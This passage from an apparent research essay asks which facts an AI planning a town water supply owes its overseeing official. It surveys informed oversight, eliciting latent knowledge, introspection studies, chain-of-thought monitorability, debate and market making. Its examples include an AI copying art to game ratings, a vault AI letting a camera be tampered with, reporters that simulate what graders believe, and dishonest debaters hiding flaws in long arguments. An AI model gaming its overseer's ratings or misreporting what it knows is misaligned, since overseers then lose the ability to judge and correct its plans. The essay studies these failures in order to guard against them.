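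However, a norm can be independent of the verdict and still be bad. In both medical cases the judges rejected the profession's habits as the standard for what patients should hear. They relied on the reasonable person instead, and "reasonable" can describe what people usually care about or what they ought to care about. Robinson used both ideas at once when he wrote of how the "average, reasonable patient" would react. This is usually harmless, but an average official might well be disgusted to learn that treated sewage enters the river upstream, while a reasonable one would look at the test results and not mind. A jury can decide such a case without choosing between the two meanings, but an AI's designers would have to choose, and if they choose what people ought to care about, they need a standard for that.

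An unusual principal causes a different problem. Suppose the new wells would dry up a disused mill pond. Few officials would ask about the pond, but this one learned to swim there and would give up a good deal to save it. Robinson's test leaves the pond out, while Kerr and Reed's includes it if the AI knows, or should know, that it matters to her. Robinson kept to the reasonable-person standard because a doctor could hardly know what each patient considers important. That argument is weaker for an AI that has handled the official's correspondence for ten years.

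But tailoring the file to her also brings back the faults of the causal test. If the AI knows the sewage would disgust her, it knows she would attach significance to it, so Kerr and Reed's wording would let that fact into the file. Their test also doesn't help with concerns the AI has no reason to suspect, such as the official's feelings about the burial ground. They do say that the adviser's role involves dialogue and that a patient's expressions of worry count as well as her specific questions. The AI would have to start that dialogue before it settled what to put in the file.

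### When an AI can find almost anything

Moderate idealization limits the relevant facts partly by how much effort it takes to find them, and finding things out has been getting easier for years. Gaus remarked on how many reasons a person has after twenty minutes on WebMD. Tyndal thought it too much to expect the walker at the bridge to get an engineering degree. When a commentator suggested that the walker could hire an engineer, Tyndal asked why anyone should expect him to do that. This objection is weaker when a capable AI can give the walker an engineer's answer in a minute.

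If "accessible" means whatever the AI could find for the official, nearly every discoverable fact is accessible, and moderate idealization becomes almost full idealization. If it means whatever she could find without the AI, the lead may not count as accessible, because she might have needed the AI's simulations to find it. Tyndal's condition about reliable sources also produces an odd result. An inspector who mentions one report gives Susan one more thing to check, but an AI could mention four thousand reports on Monday, making the official responsible for all of them, and on Friday act on what she would have concluded from reading them.

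The legal tests work better because they place the duty on whoever has the knowledge. Montgomery did not need to be able to work out the risk herself, because her obstetrician knew it and a reasonable patient would have wanted to hear it. For the water plan, the corresponding rule is that the AI should tell the official whatever it knows that she, or a reasonable official, would consider significant. The remaining limit is how much she can understand. Kerr and Reed say doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical information she cannot be expected to grasp.

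That rule covers what the AI already knows, but it must also cover what the AI should find out. A doctor's training and the practice of other doctors help settle which tests she should run before advising a patient. An AI that can run a million simulations as easily as a thousand needs a similar standard for how much investigation is enough, but it cannot take one from the customs of human engineers, who could never have run so many.

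## Relevant facts as those the AI itself relied on

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, think the overseer should know whatever the AI knows that bears on its choice of action, but no more than that. The simplest relevance test based on this view counts a fact as relevant if the AI relied on it when choosing. If the AI picked the wells because it expects the river to flood, and added an inhibitor because it expects lead in one district, the official should hear about the floods and the lead. Her file should omit the pumps' serial numbers, because they played no part in the choice.

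Applying this test doesn't require knowing whether the plan is good, because what an AI relied on is a fact about the AI. The test also works for facts that matter only together. If the AI chose the plan because the pumps and pipes match, it relied on both the pump type and the pipe type, so both go into the file even though neither would help the official by itself.

### Art that might be copied

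Paul Christiano, whose approval-directed agents depend on an overseer's ratings, described the problem behind this test in a 2016 post, "The informed oversight problem". An overseer wants to train an AI to make original art, so she rewards works that seem original and good to her. The AI could copy an obscure work. She may miss this even if she is far more intelligent than the AI, because the AI knows which work it copied and she would have to search through everything anyone has made to find it.

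Arbital's *Informed oversight* states more formally what the overseer needs. Let U(y) be the real value of an action y, and let B(y) be the rating that a strong overseer, B, gives it. A weaker agent, A, takes the action with the highest expected rating. This does no harm if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict any error in B's ratings:

E_A[B(y) − U(y)] = 0 for every action y that A considers

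The action that A expects B to rate highest is then also the one that A expects to be best.

Copying breaks this condition. Suppose A can either write a story that is worth 6 and that B would rate 6, or copy a forgotten masterpiece that B would rate 9 but that is worth nothing as original work. A knows that B will overrate the copy by 9, so it copies. If B knew where the text came from, she would rate it 0, and A would do better by writing its own story. B could rate the copy correctly with her current taste and intelligence if she had this one fact, which A already has.

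Christiano's later post, "Informed oversight", gives the example of an AI that defends a computer system against attackers. An overseer can observe everything the AI observes and still not understand what the AI has understood. Similarly, the official could receive every measurement of the well water's chemistry and never learn about the lead.

Christiano argues that the official would likely make fewer mistakes if she designed the plan herself, because people who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works, unless they found it by luck or by running a very powerful search. She doesn't get that understanding when an AI hands her a finished plan.

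### When the AI starts thinking for itself

In "Adequate oversight", Christiano argued that even an overseer who knows more than the AI loses this advantage once the AI starts thinking for itself. Suppose the town appoints a panel of hydrologists who know more than the AI on Monday. The AI spends the week simulating the town's pipes, and by Friday it has reached conclusions about them that nobody on the panel has. The hydrologists now need those conclusions, so they must either repeat the work or find some way to get them from the AI.

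An overseer has to learn what the AI knows, which can be much easier than understanding everything that happens inside it. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It saves its user from finding the line by hand, but it probably doesn't know anything the user doesn't.

It is harder to say what an AI knows. Christiano later tried to define an overseer whose beliefs we would trust over any beliefs that could reasonably be ascribed to the AI. We can't go only by what the AI states, because it may hide some of its beliefs. We also can't treat every correct answer as knowledge, because a machine that answers "yes" to every question would be right that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without knowing any number theory.

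Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the important thinking may have happened during training. A system that is searching for ways to betray its overseer has thoughts it could disclose. But training might compress the results of such a search into a fixed response, like an entry in a lookup table, and we would hardly say that a lookup table believes anything. Suppose the water AI leaves chemical storage out of its summaries because officials rated summaries higher when they left it out. It may not think about storage at all when it writes this summary. So the overseer would have to know what shaped the AI as well as what it is thinking now.

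### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about how to get such knowledge out of a model. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of them, somebody steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in its place.

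People would approve of that video. But the AI could not have predicted the video without working out that someone would tamper with the camera, so in some sense it knows that the diamond will be gone. More cameras would help against simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues expect sufficiently sophisticated plans to defeat the extra cameras too. They also dislike the idea of adding more and more sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

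Developers would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they would add a part called the reporter, which answers questions using the work the model has already done to make its predictions. They can grade its answers only when they know the truth, so they would train it on simple cases and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A direct translator puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

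| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, video clear | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, tampering obvious | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, tampering undetectable | No | Yes |

They differ only in the third row, which cannot appear in the training data because the graders would get it wrong. If the graders make a mistake in the easier cases, the human simulator even fits their answers better, since it copies the mistake.

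If the water AI's reporter were a human simulator, it would report to the official that the wells have no lead problem whenever a competent engineer with the same documents would have missed the problem. The official's file would then contain only what she could have learned without the AI.

A direct translator needs a rule for converting the model's description of the world into a person's. If the model records what is at each point in space, a simple rule can convert that into "the diamond is in the vault" or "the diamond is in a robber's pack". But a corrosion model might describe the pipes by thousands of chemical concentrations, and there may be no known rule for converting those into "the tap water is safe".

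### Why correct grading may not produce honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Suppose the question is about Y, the agent observes o, and Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. The answer y is honest if

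Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′.

Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers can therefore reward honesty by rewarding correct answers, as long as they can tell which answers are correct.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of programs as working or faulty. An AI trained on those labels could learn to predict either whether a program works or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions would differ when a program contains a fault too subtle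 for the engineer to find.

The second result shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any one of several agents that perform equally well. Developers could try to avoid this result by favouring one kind of internal mechanism over another. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what really happened. A reporter might still earn the reward by responding to a difference unrelated to the diamond.

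Other researchers have tried to train the honest reporter directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona that can draw on the model's internal states and report what the main persona knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it which quality to expect, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. For the water plan, the ideal evaluator would be someone who could see inside every pipe. The developers have never had such an evaluator, so they would be relying on the model to extrapolate correctly to answers they couldn't grade.

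### Asking a model what drove its choice

Training a model to make choices for known reasons, then asking for the reasons, avoids some of this difficulty. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character chose the option with the higher total,

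Σ wᵢoᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and oᵢ is the option's score on it.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the models' actual weights. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not work out the answers from common sense about condos, since the weights were random, and they could not look back at their own choices, since those were made in other conversations.

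| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the model before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after it learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved their reports about preferences they had not acquired in the experiment, which suggests that it taught them more than one narrow task.

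These correlations are substantial, but an official could not rely on them. Squaring a correlation of 0.75 gives about 0.56, so the best reports account for a little over half of the variation in the real weights. An AI might tell the official that it weighed lead more heavily than water bills when it had done the reverse.

A model can also make good decisions without reporting its preferences accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar experiment with open models of several sizes. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, decided well but misreported their preferences so badly that their faithfulness scores were negative. A model with 32 billion parameters began to report faithfully partway through its training, even though nobody had trained it to report on itself. Its faithfulness rose to 0.83 while its decisions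 improved only modestly.

Larger models are also good at reporting how likely they think something is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred each model's underlying belief about an event from many of its responses and used that belief to predict its other outputs. They then made the same predictions from a single probability the model stated. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it did much worse for weak models. A model that told the official that lead was unlikely and then planned as if it were likely would do badly on this test.

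Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical about what explains such results. In earlier experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. In other experiments, models noticed when researchers directly altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards an idea. In those trials too, four open models often reported that someone had altered their internal activity. The models seem to have noticed that something was unusual without knowing what it was.

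The official should care where a report's accuracy comes from, though she has little reason to care whether the report counts as introspection. A model that guesses its reasons from the question will be right only when its reasons are ordinary, and an overseer most needs to hear about the strange ones. Plunkett and colleagues' use of random weights rules out that kind of guessing, but the models may still be reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they make it, a possibility Singh and colleagues mention. An AI relying on stored knowledge might truthfully say that it usually puts safety first without noticing that it didn't this time.

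### Reading the AI's working

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the official could read that instead of asking questions afterwards. Researchers test whether such reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint also mentions it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints they had used.

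Models are more likely to leave out a hint they used if it took little work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints, which a model can follow immediately, with complex ones, which it has to work out. All eleven models sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though the worst did so about ten times as often as the best. With complex hints, all but Qwen3.5-122B rarely did this. A model that needs to write something down to use it will tend to reveal it. The official might therefore find the corrosion calculation in the AI's written reasoning, but no mention there of a passing remark in its instructions that the mayor likes the wells.

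That protection weakens as models need to write out less of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests models before release, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated. If this continues, the AI could work out the lead problem without leaving any trace in the text.

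Another approach is to change a fact and see whether the AI's decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that judges whether Jordan was being a generous colleague or taking credit. Adding the word "secretly" flips the verdict, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An explanation that still described a generous colleague would misstate what drove the decision. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, how they would have behaved if the input had been different. The official could ask whether the AI would still recommend the wells if every pipe were plastic, and engineers could check the answer by rerunning the AI with that fact changed.

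This gives "relied on" a meaning that people can test from outside, but the test can miss facts the AI did rely on. Suppose the river's flooding and the wells' low price are each enough for the AI to recommend the wells. Changing either fact alone would not change the recommendation, so by this test the AI relied on neither. The engineers would have to change both together, and they can change only the facts they think of. They could also find that an explanation mentions the right fact without learning why it does. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that a match between explanation and behaviour does not show that the real cause of the decision also produced the explanation.

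### What the AI used and what the official cares about

Even if the AI's reasoning were perfectly readable, the test would count far too many facts as relevant. The choice of wells may depend on the roughness of the pipes, the price of copper and several hundred settings in the flow model, and the official would not want to hear about most of them. The AI could list only the facts that would reverse its recommendation if they were false, but if the plan was designed to barely fit the budget, an error in any of two hundred prices might reverse it.

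This definition would also leave out relevant facts that the AI doesn't know, such as the burial ground if nobody has told the AI about it. Informed oversight is meant to stop an AI from exploiting something it knows and its overseer does not, as when it copies a forgotten masterpiece. It was never meant to prevent mistakes that come from the AI's own ignorance, since an AI cannot exploit a fact it has never come across. The official may still approve a plan she would have hated had she known about the site, but her ignorance will not be the reason the AI chose it.

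Facts that the AI knows but has no use for are more dangerous. Suppose its instructions are to supply safe water at the lowest cost. The land records it reads mention the burial ground, but the AI ignores this because it affects neither safety nor cost. The test then leaves the burial ground out of the file because the AI does not share the official's concern. An AI that cares less about its principal's concerns will include fewer of them among its reasons, even though she then has more need to hear about them.

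For this reason, the official needs access to what the AI knows, including what it did not use. But an AI that has read the town's archives knows millions of things, so the designers need another test to pick out the ones that bear on her decision. Christiano and colleagues implicitly use one when they say they want the vault's AI to provide facts that "would change our evaluation of the predicted future if we learned them". This is the causal test applied to everything the AI knows, and it has the same problem with disgust at treated sewage unless the designers also require accurate understanding and sound reasoning.

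An AI like Christiano's Arthur has a further problem, because it chooses actions by predicting what its overseer would approve of if she were informed. If being informed means knowing the facts Arthur relied on, he can't predict her verdict until he knows which facts he relied on in choosing the action, but he can't choose the action until he has predicted her verdict. This circularity disappears if one system drafts the plan for a fixed purpose, such as safe water at low cost, and the official then judges the plan with access to that system's reasons and knowledge.

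The official would not have to read all of that knowledge if she could question the system and trust its answers. In the vault example, if the system answers that the diamond is gone, that is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understands how the thief got in. The official could likewise ask whether children in every district will have safe water, and refuse to sign if the answer is no, without learning any corrosion chemistry. She could also ask about a burial ground, if it occurred to her that there might be one.

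## Who selects the facts

An official who questions the AI that wrote the water plan chooses which facts to ask about. She could instead let that AI choose, or have a second AI argue with it. A relevance test can't determine which of these she should do. The lead is relevant whoever applies the test, but someone has to think of it, expect it to matter to her and tell her about it.

### The AI that wrote the plan

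The AI that wrote the plan knows the most about it. It ran the simulations and read the land records, so it can compare the lead with the thousands of other facts it could report. It can also score facts in sets instead of one at a time. The official doesn't have to spend any of her week working out what to ask. If the AI understands what she cares about, nobody else is likely to prepare a better file.

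If the selector doesn't understand something, as with the burial ground, the plan and the file will contain the same mistake. This can happen without any intention to deceive her, and a selector with its own aims could do worse.

The AI also makes choices long before it writes the file. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI systems acquire authority by defining what a decision is about, for example when software turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The water AI would do this if it measured safety by the share of homes within the legal limit for lead. It could then report every fact that affects that measure, and the official might still not learn that the homes above the limit are all on the same few streets.

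### When a machine should offer advice

Giacchetta and colleagues tested a machine selector on people. In their setting a person has to classify something, such as an email that may be fraudulent, and a machine-learning model can offer its own prediction as advice. A separate selector decides, case by case, whether the person sees the advice. Let r₀(x) be the chance that a person gets case x wrong without the advice, and r₁(x) the chance with it. The value of showing the advice is

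VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

VoI(x) is negative if the advice makes a mistake more likely. The selector has a budget B, the largest share of cases on which it may show advice. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best rule is to show advice whenever VoI(x) ≥ λ. Here λ is the cut-off that only a share B of cases exceed, or zero if that cut-off is negative.

Suppose that, out of ten emails, advice would cut the chance of error by 20 percentage points on one, 15 on a second and 5 on a third, and would do harm on the other seven. With a budget of two emails, the selector shows advice on the two where it helps most. With a budget of seven, it shows advice on only the three where it helps.

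Nobody can watch the same person judge the same email for the first time both with and without advice, so the researchers estimated the two risks from different people. Their email data came from 300 participants, some of whom saw advice and some of whom did not. For images, they combined two earlier studies in which people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, with or without a list of likely categories. They then calculated how accurate people would be under different rules:

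| Rule | Emails | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Never show advice | 79% | 77% |
| Always show advice | 76% | 85% |
| Selective rule at its best budget | 81% | 86% |

Showing advice on every email did worse than showing none. A simpler rule that showed advice only on the hardest emails never beat showing none, because people don't always benefit from advice on a hard case. The selective rule did best with a budget of 30%. At large budgets it did slightly worse than showing no advice, because its estimates of the advice's value were too high for some emails. Such errors can provably make a selector worse than showing no advice, but only by an amount that depends on how inaccurate its estimates are.

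Two user studies followed, in which 545 people each judged 20 emails or 20 images. For some participants, the selector chose when to show advice. The others asked for it when they wanted it. The limit on advice was either 6 or 14 of the 20 items.

| | Selector chose | Person chose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images | 80% | 77% |
| Accuracy on emails | 82% | 83% |
| Followed the advice on images | 91% | 93% |
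| Followed the advice on emails | 85% | 96% |

Of the four differences, only those in image accuracy and in following email advice were statistically significant. People who received unrequested advice on emails would have been 85% accurate if they had always followed it. They may have discounted it because they hadn't asked for it. But people tend to ask for advice when they have no firm view, which would also make them more likely to follow it. The studies weren't designed to separate these explanations.

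The three-point gain on images could come from the selector giving more advice rather than choosing better cases. Advice helped with most images, and the selector gave it on 6 or 14, depending on the limit, while people who chose for themselves asked for it on an average of only 3.7 or 6.0. Those people also had a reason to hold back, because the researchers had told them that a tie for a bonus would go to whoever made fewer requests.

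Giacchetta and colleagues concede that their system decides only whether to disclose information, not which information to disclose. It shows or hides the model's own classification, so the equivalent for the water plan would be the AI's recommendation, not the lead. The selector predicts how an average person will respond. It learned from hundreds of similar cases with known answers, whereas the official decides on a new water supply perhaps once in her career.

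### The official's own questions

Having the official ask the questions protects her independence, because an AI that only answers cannot choose the topic. The AI also does not need a model of her values. If she cares about the mill pond, she will ask how the wells would affect it, even if the AI had no reason to expect the question. She can also stop when she has heard enough, and the studies of emails suggest that she will take an answer more seriously if she requested it.

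However, she can ask only about what occurs to her. An expert in public finance has little reason to wonder whether well water is more corrosive than river water. In Giacchetta and colleagues' email study, people could ask for advice on up to six emails, and 31% of their requests were on emails where the selector would have shown advice. The selector would have shown advice on 25% of all the emails, so people were only slightly better than chance at finding the ones where it expected advice to help, though they may have had good reasons of their own for asking.

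She could end by asking the AI what else she would want to know, and an honest AI might then mention the lead. But the AI would again be selecting the facts, because it would have to predict what she would care about.

Her questions also give her no control over whether the answers are true. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true after questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side. Their accuracy was 61.4% before the conversation and 60.0% after. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it. When they began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026)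 also found no benefit from a single adviser, with accuracy at 51% before and 49% after.

These advisers were wrong half the time by design, so an AI that tried to answer correctly would have helped people more. But the experiments show that questioning does little to protect someone from an adviser that is wrong and argues well. The official can catch a contradiction between two answers, but the AI can give her false answers that are consistent with each other.

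### Debate

A rival AI can check those answers and raise matters she has not thought of. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an AI that writes a large change to a computer program. A rival AI claims that one function in the change returns a wrong value. The two AIs trace the error to a library, a package of ready-made code, and then disagree about which version the live system uses. A human can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

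For the water plan, a debate could go like this:

1. One AI argues that the official should approve, because the tap water will be safe. Its rival disputes this.
2. The first AI splits its claim into smaller ones, including that the treatment works will add the inhibitor every day.
3. The rival disputes the claim about the inhibitor, and the first AI splits that too. One part is that the works always has enough of the chemical in store.
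4. The rival disputes the claim about the store, which is small enough for the official to check. She opens the stock records and finds two gaps of about a week each.
5. The rival wins. Training rewards it, so both AIs learn to make claims that survive this kind of check.

If each claim splits into ten, three rounds of splitting produce a thousand small claims, and the official checks only one of them. She can trust the others as long as the rival could have found any false claim among them, because it would have gained by attacking it.

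Each AI states the facts it expects to gain from, so neither needs a definition of relevance. A fact counts against the plan if the other side has no good answer to it. Neither side mentions the serial numbers, because they help nobody. The official would have dismissed the store's record of running out if it had only appeared in a file, but the rival brings it up because it gains by explaining that a missed dose lets lead into the water. The rival also has a reason to search the land records for things the planning AI had no use for. It will raise the burial ground if it predicts that the official will care about it, whether or not the rival cares itself.

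In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe several other ways that debaters can win, which they encountered when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, because that copy doesn't know how the debate went on. A debater could also make several true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving the opponent with no single claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

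Barnes and Christiano also needed a rule for judging probabilities. Suppose the inhibitor has a 98% chance of arriving on time, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge waits for the delivery and rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano used a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence heavily the two times the delivery is late, so that an honest estimate earns the best average score.

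### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed a different contest in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human will think at the end of the process. Another, the adversary, looks for whatever message would move the human furthest from that forecast. The predictor then forecasts again with the message in view, and the process repeats until its forecasts stop changing. With the revised water plan, which replaces the old pipes before the wells open, it might run as follows:

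| Forecast that she will approve | What the adversary tells her | Chance that she approves after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The well water will draw lead out of old pipes | 10% |
| 10% | The town will replace those pipes first | 85% |
| 85% | Nothing it could say would move her | 85% |

Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can influence the event it bets on. When the forecast is 80%, a share that pays a dollar if the official refuses costs 20 cents. The adversary buys these shares and then tells her about the lead, which raises their value to 90 cents each. If the adversary can't profit this way, no available message would shift the forecast. After enough training, the predictor's initial forecast should be 85%, without anyone mentioning the lead or the pipes. The developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to estimate what the official would think after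 hearing everything relevant.

For this to work, the adversary must be short-sighted, optimizing only its next message. It then has an incentive to disclose everything useful at once, so it would report the pump and pipe types together. If it planned ahead, it could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each.

Hubinger thinks market making covers more than debate, because a debate reveals the best arguments for two positions, while the adversary in market making can use arguments for any position. But debate is easier for the judge, because the official can settle it by checking one entry in the stock records. In market making, she has to reach a sound view of the whole plan from the messages she receives. If the case for the plan has a thousand steps and she has time for fifty, the predictor will learn to predict what she thinks after fifty.

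*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) recommends market making between language models as an alternative to debate, arguing that it replaces a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives. That contrast seems too strong for Hubinger's version, which rewards the adversary for changing a person's mind.

### What wins a contest

Market making applies the causal test by having a machine search for the facts. A message is relevant if it changes the official's view, and the search ends when no further message would change it, which is also where Kawall's sufficient set ended. Debate applies the same test less directly, since a debater benefits from raising a fact if it changes the judge's view. Both methods therefore reward an AI for telling the official about the treated sewage in the river if disgust would make her favour the wells.

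A rival AI can fix part of this. If the official now believes that the river makes people ill, the rival gains by showing her years of clean test results. It can also restate any figure that its opponent has worded to alarm her. The contest gives the rival a motive to correct her picture of the plan, which the simple causal test did not. But it does not remove any disgust she still feels after the correction, and Hubinger accepts that either contest could settle on a false answer if people find the false arguments more convincing than the true ones. A contest might also never settle, if for every verdict there is some photograph that would reverse it.

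Some facts help neither side. Suppose that fixing leaks in the old mains would save enough water for the town to shut its river intake during floods without needing the wells. An AI that must argue for the wells has no reason to mention this, and neither does one that must argue for changing nothing. A rival free to defeat the plan in any way it can would mention the leaks. The wording of the question therefore partly determines, before the contest begins, which facts will come up, much as Ji argues.

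Two AIs may also share a gap in what they know about the official. If both are copies of one model that does not expect her to care about the mill pond, neither will bring it up. She can fill this gap by asking her own questions, while a rival AI can raise facts she would never have asked about, such as the corrosion. She therefore has good reason to use both questions and debate, and to ask her questions first so that the debaters learn what she cares about.

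### Arguments too long to check

Debate relies on the opposing debater to find the false claim. Barnes and Christiano discovered that people arguing for wrong answers could often prevent this by building an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns an enormous number, RSA-2048, that nobody knew how to factor. A quick test shows that it has factors, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One of the two must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further leaves the honest debater in the same position.

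Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who could see that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. At each step, the dishonest debater chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After many steps, the debater had made several false claims that nobody noticed.

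The AI that defends the water plan could do the same with a thousand-step argument that no lead will reach the taps. Its rival may be sure from the experience of other towns that the argument is wrong, but not know which step is false. If only one step is false, checking 20 steps at random finds it 2% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would look much the same to the judge, who in both cases sees one side say that some step is probably wrong and the other say that every step is right.

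The problem arises because experts often cannot set out their reasons step by step. An engineer may recognize dangerous water from long experience, but to persuade a layperson she would have to construct a long argument unrelated to how she reached her view. The official can therefore learn from a debate which facts support the plan without learning which ones the AI relied on. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

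### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. They call the AI that makes the argument the prover and its critic the estimator.

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator states how likely each of these is to be true, and how likely the various combinations are.
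3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim the prover picked, until they reach one that a human can judge.
5. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's errors and loses if it was wrong. The estimator's score is the reverse.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits its argument into ten claims, and both the prover and the estimator know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. The prover must now find a claim on which the estimator is badly wrong. It will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate was off by only 10 points. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate there will be off by at most about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost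 nothing from hiding an error that it can't find either.

The estimator could abuse this by casting a little doubt on every part of an honest argument. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is fairly small. An argument with ten parts that must all be true has ρ = 10, because a 1% doubt about each part can add up to 10%. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies found a drug effective. The majority changes only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ = 4.

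Training is also easier when arguments are stable. The number of debates needed before the AIs get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 10 and 64 when ρ is 4.

The case for the inhibitor is not very stable, because the chemical has to arrive, the store has to keep it dry, the pump has to work and someone has to set the right dose. An honest prover could lose with that argument even if the dosing would work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such losses, since the protocol cannot distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one, and they think people should distrust conclusions that depend on many uncertain parts. The water AI could also replace the old pipes, which would give the town a second protection against lead and make the argument for the plan more stable.

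The results are theoretical, and an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and corrected. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces one. The bound on the computation the estimator needs also grows about eightfold with every claim added to a split, so each split must be small. Even a perfect version would only help establish whether a claim is true, and would not reveal matters that nobody asked about.

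### Debates in front of people and weaker AIs

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues measured judges' accuracy before and after a debate:

| Study | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People, on COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, on science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups of people, by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
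| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
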